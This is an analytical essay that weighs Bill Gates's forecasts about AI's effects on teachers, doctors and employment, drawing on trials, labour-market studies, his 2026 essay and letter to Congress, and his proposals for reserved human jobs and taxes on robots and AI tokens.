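Teachers may be getting more out of AI than their students are. AI can shorten lesson planning, and at one American university, teaching assistants who were given AI suggestions wrote nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. But when researchers gave secondary teachers in Türkiye a general AI assistant, their students' motivation and confidence fell, and test scores dropped among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers had mostly used the AI's materials with little revision. Meltzer (2026) covers the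 Stanford review in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*. Hiding AI use from students, as that headline recommends, may not help, because nobody had told the Turkish students that their teachers were using AI.

The 18 months in Gates's April 2023 forecast ended in October 2024. His prediction about feedback on writing has held up fairly well. In a later German trial, pupils produced similar writing whether their feedback came from AI or teachers, though it is unclear how many ordinary schools had adopted AI feedback by the deadline. Researchers have not shown that the more famous version, that chatbots would help children learn to read, came true on time. Two years later, Walker and colleagues found that new research focused on science and computing, with much less on literacy.

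The two largest school districts in the United States are now restricting students' use of generative AI. In September 2026 New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Their caution is easy to defend for homework, since Prothero (2025), in *Is AI Good for Students?*, reports that educators worry about chatbots letting students bypass learning. But a general ban probably also rules out the kind of supervised lesson that worked in Sierra Leone.

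### Are there fewer doctors and teachers?

The United States has more than 800,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and roughly three million for schoolteachers. In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that doctors' jobs would grow by about 3% between 2024 and 2034 and that schoolteachers' jobs would shrink by about 2%. A drop in the number of children is a more likely cause of that decline than AI. However, the bureau relies heavily on past trends in its forecasts, so it would probably miss a sudden change.

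In the Kenyan and American trials, AI improved some of the work without reducing the need for staff. The median consultation in Kenya took 11 minutes with or without AI, so the clinics could not have seen more patients per officer. The American teaching assistants gave more feedback with AI but didn't save any time. But in Swedish breast screening, AI removed a large amount of work that hospitals pay radiologists to do.

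Anthony Picciano, an education scholar at the City University of New York, responded on his blog to CNBC's article about Gates's 2025 remarks. He agreed that AI would come to dominate much of what people do but expected this to take much longer than ten years. He seems right about the slower timeline, based on the evidence from schools.

### The professions' objections

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist doctors. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy in 2024 that students and educators must remain at the centre of education. Both organisations have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, though their arguments may still be right.

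A chatbot cannot press on an abdomen, so someone must still examine patients, but that person needn't be a doctor. In Microsoft's simulations, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the findings. A health system could hire more people like Kenya's clinical officers to do this and leave more of the diagnosis to AI, so the need for physical examination may not protect physicians' jobs.

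Liability gives doctors firmer protection from replacement for now. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians has been free since April 2026 to verified American clinicians, who remain responsible for decisions about care. As long as the law holds a person responsible for those decisions, hospitals will need people who can approve them. It is unclear how many they will need, since one doctor might approve AI advice for far more patients than they could see alone.

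Distrust of AI is a weaker objection than it sounds, because many people evidently use its health advice even though they may not fully trust it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes earlier research in which physicians rated a language model's answers as better and more empathetic than other physicians' answers, without knowing who had written them. People tend to become more reserved when they know AI wrote the advice. Yet Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly.

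The case for keeping teachers is stronger on motivation. In one American study of middle schools, adding an AI tutor to a maths platform produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Software can impose that rule, but someone still has to get a bored child to sit down and start. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which free tutoring at home doesn't do. A school could hire a cheaper supervisor for a room of pupils using AI tutors, but that would be risky given what happened to motivation in Türkiye.

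### A human in charge

Gates now accepts much of this. In an August 2026 essay, which one website ran in shortened form as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he predicts that education and mental health care will combine people and AI, "with a human in charge" who uses AI to do more. He expects AI to help primary-care doctors make better diagnoses and keep in touch with patients between visits. But he also expects AI to take over triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, from trained workers.

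In an interview about the essay, Gates said "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI in education and health care, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*. Society might protect a profession while its members use AI to improve their work. This is closer to what he wrote in 2023, that software would never replace what teachers and students do together, than to the headlines of 2025. It also leaves open how many jobs would remain, since one teacher for 25 pupils and one for 100 would both fit his description.

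Gates sets his clearest limit on a single task, telling people that they have an incurable disease. He sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't do this, and adds, "Yet it shouldn't." A hospital could respect that limit and still leave the diagnosis to a machine.

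## Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates, as Gates now says?

In March 2023 Gates expected AI to make office workers more productive. In August 2026 he wrote, "Many jobs will disappear forever." So far the job losses that researchers have linked to AI are small and fall mostly on young people in a few kinds of office work. Gates calls these losses modest, but he warns about what employers will do once AI no longer needs a person to check its work.

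### From helper to threat

In his March 2023 essay, Gates compared the language model GPT to a white-collar worker who is always available to help. He said AI would soon help people do sales, customer service and document handling more efficiently. Sales and customer support are now near the top of his list of jobs at risk. In 2023 he already wanted governments to help workers change roles, but he also thought "the demand for people who help other people will never go away."

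That November he told the comedian Trevor Noah that if society eventually needed people to work only three days a week, "that's probably OK". Royle (2023) reports in *Bill Gates teases the possibility of a 3-day work week* that he expected workers freed by AI to look after elderly people better and make smaller school classes possible, with extra leisure coming after that. On Fallon's show in 2025 he asked, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" Fore (2025), in *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming*, turned this question into a forecast with a ten-year deadline, which Gates had not given.

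A shorter work week helps people only if they still earn enough to live on. Someone who goes from five days to three at the same hourly wage loses 40% of their pay, so employers or governments would have to pass on some of the gains from AI. Gates touched on this in his January 2026 letter, reproduced in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026). He wrote that "in a mathematical sense" society should be able to share the gains so that everyone benefits, perhaps through a shorter week. Although he called himself an optimist, he expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years. He said it was starting to disrupt software development, but warehouse work and phone support were "not quite there yet".

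By 26 August, when Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), he was much gloomier about work. He wrote that AI might not push American unemployment to the roughly 25% it reached in 1933, but that the job losses would not go away when the economy recovered. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said there was "a very high chance" that AI would do more harm than good on its current course. He also told Axios that he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market.

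In his letter to Congress of 4 December, Gates is a little more careful, saying that many jobs will disappear, "some permanently". *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes his warning that if lawmakers wait until the effect is much larger, "it will be too late". In the fourth of his seven steps, he asks for better tracking of the job market, retraining that starts now and tax rules that favour employment, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026). The other steps cover the government's use and oversight of AI, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and rules for children's AI companions.

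Gates seems to have mentioned the Depression because of the scale of the government's response, although the summary above Fried's *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (2026) describes the letter as a warning of "Depression-scale job losses". Marsano reports that Gates cited the Depression, the G.I. Bill and Covid as times when Washington had acted on a huge scale.

### Why he changed his mind

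According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates told the New York Times that technology had stunned him three times, most recently this year, when he looked closely at Claude Code. His reaction to being outdone at programming, the subject he knows best, was "What the hell?" In January he had written only that AI made software developers at least twice as efficient.

Gates's shock is good evidence about programming, but less so about other work. A computer can run code and check whether it works, which makes programming unusually easy for AI to practise. Nobody can test a sales call or a visit to a frail patient that way. Gates also hasn't written software for a living in decades, so a tool that programs better than he does might still be worse than a working engineer.

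Gates also told GeekWire he was speaking out because AI developers used to name dangers, including large job losses, as points at which they would stop and think. He believes they are now "in the process of crossing every single one". His claim about jobs is hard to reconcile with his own essay, where he says AI has hit white-collar work only "modestly".

### The argument

Gates's case for lasting job losses rests on three premises:

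1. AI can do the thinking that employers now pay people for, including the thinking in whatever new jobs the economy creates.
2. It will spread through the economy within about a decade, too fast for many workers to retrain.
3. It will affect so many industries at once that none can take in the people whom the others lay off.

Gates doesn't set out the argument this formally, and the decade is inferred from his January letter, where he names job disruption as one of the two big challenges of "the next decade". The conclusion depends on all three premises. If AI can do the thinking but takes 50 years to spread, most workers can retire before it reaches their jobs. If it spreads quickly but leaves one large industry short of staff, people can move there.

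### Can AI replace the thinking?

In the twentieth century, Americans who left farming could move into office jobs because machines had replaced physical labor and the new jobs required thinking. Gates argues that workers will lose this option when machines can think too.

According to Redmond Channel Partner, Gates thinks the critical moment will come when AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised. This threshold makes sense because AI makes workers more productive while they still have to check its output, but may make them unnecessary once they don't. Agents had not reached that point by late 2026. On ShellBench, the test of everyday requests, the best model succeeded in all three attempts on only about half the tasks.

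Gates thinks the reliability problem won't last. He writes in the August essay that until recently AI models couldn't solve a simple Sudoku puzzle or count the R's in "strawberry", but that researchers are quickly fixing such faults by building models that check their own work. In his January letter, he also warned that missed deadlines for human-level AI give people the false impression that it will never arrive. That is fair, but it doesn't help us judge when AI will be ready to work alone.

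Gates thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, so his argument doesn't depend on AI outdoing the best professionals. A law firm could stop hiring trainees once AI does their work acceptably for less money.

### Is it spreading fast enough?

In the August essay, Gates estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to change how people worked. He expects AI to do so much faster, and the effects should appear first among people starting their careers. Gates writes that employment has fallen significantly among young workers in vulnerable jobs but not among their older colleagues.

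This matches the findings of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in work that AI tends to automate rather than mainly assist. The economists suggest that AI can reproduce what graduates learn from books more easily than what older colleagues have learnt on the job.

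Other causes are possible, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The economists compared workers within the same firms, which rules out some explanations of this kind, but a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

Broader studies found much smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (2025), found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole almost three years after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbots to official records in Denmark and found practically no effect on pay or hours. These results can all be true because people in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the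 workforce. But all three studies date from 2025, so they measure the effects of chatbots much better than those of the agents that alarmed Gates.

According to Marsano, Gates's December letter still described the effect on jobs as relatively small, so even he doesn't think mass replacement has begun. But a technology's effects can take a long time to appear. Computers had been in offices for decades before American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Small effects so far don't show that Gates is wrong about 2035, although the same history suggests companies may take longer to reorganise around AI than he expects.

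### Is there nowhere left to go?

History strongly supports economists who expect new jobs to appear. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Hardly anyone in 1940 could have named those jobs, so our inability to name the new jobs of 2040 is weak evidence that none will appear.

Bessen and Cianciolo (2017), in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, took this side against Gates nine years ago. Bessen, an economist, is known for his research on bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each American branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for years. (It has fallen since, as customers moved online.)

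Gates accepts that the same thing can happen in software, noting in his January letter that cheaper code increases the demand for code. If AI doubles each engineer's output, the number of engineers stays the same when demand for software also doubles, and rises when demand grows by more than that. In August he still expected this extra demand to make net losses in software engineering smaller than elsewhere, "as long as some tasks, such as design, are better done by humans". Once AI designs the software too, extra demand may create no work for engineers.

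Banks still needed people for whatever cash machines couldn't do, but Gates thinks AI will leave too little of that kind of work. This is his general reply to the economists, and it is a serious one, but it assumes that AI will be both better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. According to Axios, the August essay also predicts "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment. That comparison is too demanding, because new jobs only have to replace the ones that disappear.

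The claim that no industry can absorb displaced workers is the weakest of the three. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects home health and personal care aides to gain more jobs between 2024 and 2034 than any other occupation. Gates himself relied on this kind of demand in 2023. He now objects that you can't tell a 55-year-old construction worker to go to an elder care facility "and expect them to find it fulfilling". He may well be right, and the pay is poor too. But these are reasons to think the available jobs will be bad for the people who need them, not that there will be no jobs.

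### Human Reserved

Gates compares "Human Reserved" work to a nature reserve, where a country could build roads but chooses not to. GeekWire reports that he got the idea partly from watching the carers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease.

The protection could be permanent or temporary. Gates suggested to Axios that people are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service, and Fried reports that Gates added teaching in his December letter. Temporary protection would cover people who can't realistically start again, such as factory workers nearing the end of their careers. Society could also phase AI into an occupation over years or decades.

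He has tried to work out how far this could go, partly in conversation with Claude. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it" 40% of jobs could be reserved at first, "but that's as high as I can get." GeekWire describes the 40% as a share of work rather than jobs, which he hoped to reach with shorter working days and earlier retirement. If that means 40% of today's hours, shared equally among today's workers, it comes to a two-day week, the shorter of the two options he had mentioned to Fallon. He now treats a shorter week as an emergency measure, though in 2023 he had presented it as a pleasant possibility.

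Gates admits he doesn't know who would choose which jobs to reserve or how to stop companies from cheating. Foreign competition would make some jobs harder to protect than others. Parents can't import childcare, so if a country reserved those jobs, its own families and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Protecting factory workers would probably also require tariffs or subsidies, because the country could import goods such as car parts instead. Temporary protection for older workers also wouldn't help people in their early twenties, who are the ones losing ground so far.

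### Taxing robots and tokens

Gates also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies bill for AI use. He complains that American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. Employers can deduct wages immediately too, so the difference is the payroll tax.

In the essay, Gates mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses their job to a $10-an-hour robot, but he doesn't calculate what tax would save the job, so the calculation here is only an illustration. The employer's payroll tax is 7.65%, so the worker costs $21.53 an hour before health insurance and other benefits. It would take a tax of about $11.53 an hour to make the robot cost as much as the worker, which is more than the robot itself costs. Payroll tax accounts for just $1.53 of the difference.

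A smaller tax would raise money without saving this job. The worker and the employer each pay 7.65%, so the government loses $3.06 an hour in payroll taxes when the robot replaces the worker. A robot tax of $3.06 would replace that money, but the employer would still save $8.47 an hour by switching. Gates says only that a tax would slow the change "a little" and help pay for retraining and a safety net, which is about right on these numbers. The tax would save jobs only where the robot is slightly cheaper than the person.

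Without any tax, the worker could keep the job by accepting about $9.29 an hour. Counting jobs would miss that pay cut. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates wants help for people whose hours or wages fall, as well as for those who lose their jobs.

When Gates first proposed a robot tax in 2017, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, warned that it would slow growth and could reduce hiring where robots make workers more useful. For example, a builder with a robot that lifts plasterboard might win more contracts and hire more people. Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country growing rich from AI can afford "a little inefficiency". This is a fair answer to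 Summers, but it doesn't address Seamans's warning that the tax could reduce hiring, which would defeat its purpose.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, shares much of Gates's worry but disputes his remedy. Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agrees that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the taxes that fund the safety net. He told ABC News that a tax on robots that replace workers makes sense, but that taxing tokens is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it measures effort rather than lost jobs. He also fears a token tax would push companies towards Chinese models, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

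Etzioni is right about the keystrokes, because a clinic that uses AI to advise patients who have no doctor would pay the tax without replacing anyone. Gates wants to spare "purely beneficial uses" such as cheaper medicine and education, but officials would have to decide which uses those are, and the same model may both tutor children and replace paralegals. The problem of foreign models looks easier to solve. A government could tax companies on the AI they use wherever the servers are, just as many countries already charge sales tax on foreign digital services.

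Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects both taxes, although Fortune (2026) reports that he is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more. He has an obvious interest, since a tax on AI use would probably reduce demand for his chips. Taxing the rich could still be the better way to fund a safety net, because it doesn't require anyone to define a robot, but it wouldn't discourage employers from replacing workers.

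### The people who reject the alarm

CTV News expected pushback against the August essay from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blame "doomer" attitudes for giving AI a bad name. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, had already made an optimistic case about jobs in 2023. He argued that people confuse productivity with job displacement, and pointed out that nobody in 1995 expected the world to have five million web designers. Gates answers that AI is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He also says, though outsiders can't check it, that industry leaders are far more worried in private than in public.

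The other objection is that a country that holds back will lose to its rivals. Gates used to make this argument. In 2023, as Hutchinson recalls, he told ABC News that a pause by "the good guys" alone would probably backfire, because everyone else would carry on. He now writes that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he doesn't expect one. Most of what he wants for workers doesn't depend on such a plan. The United States could reserve teaching jobs for people, or tax the robots in its hotels, without slowing AI research, and it could drop either measure if the jobs turned out to be safe.
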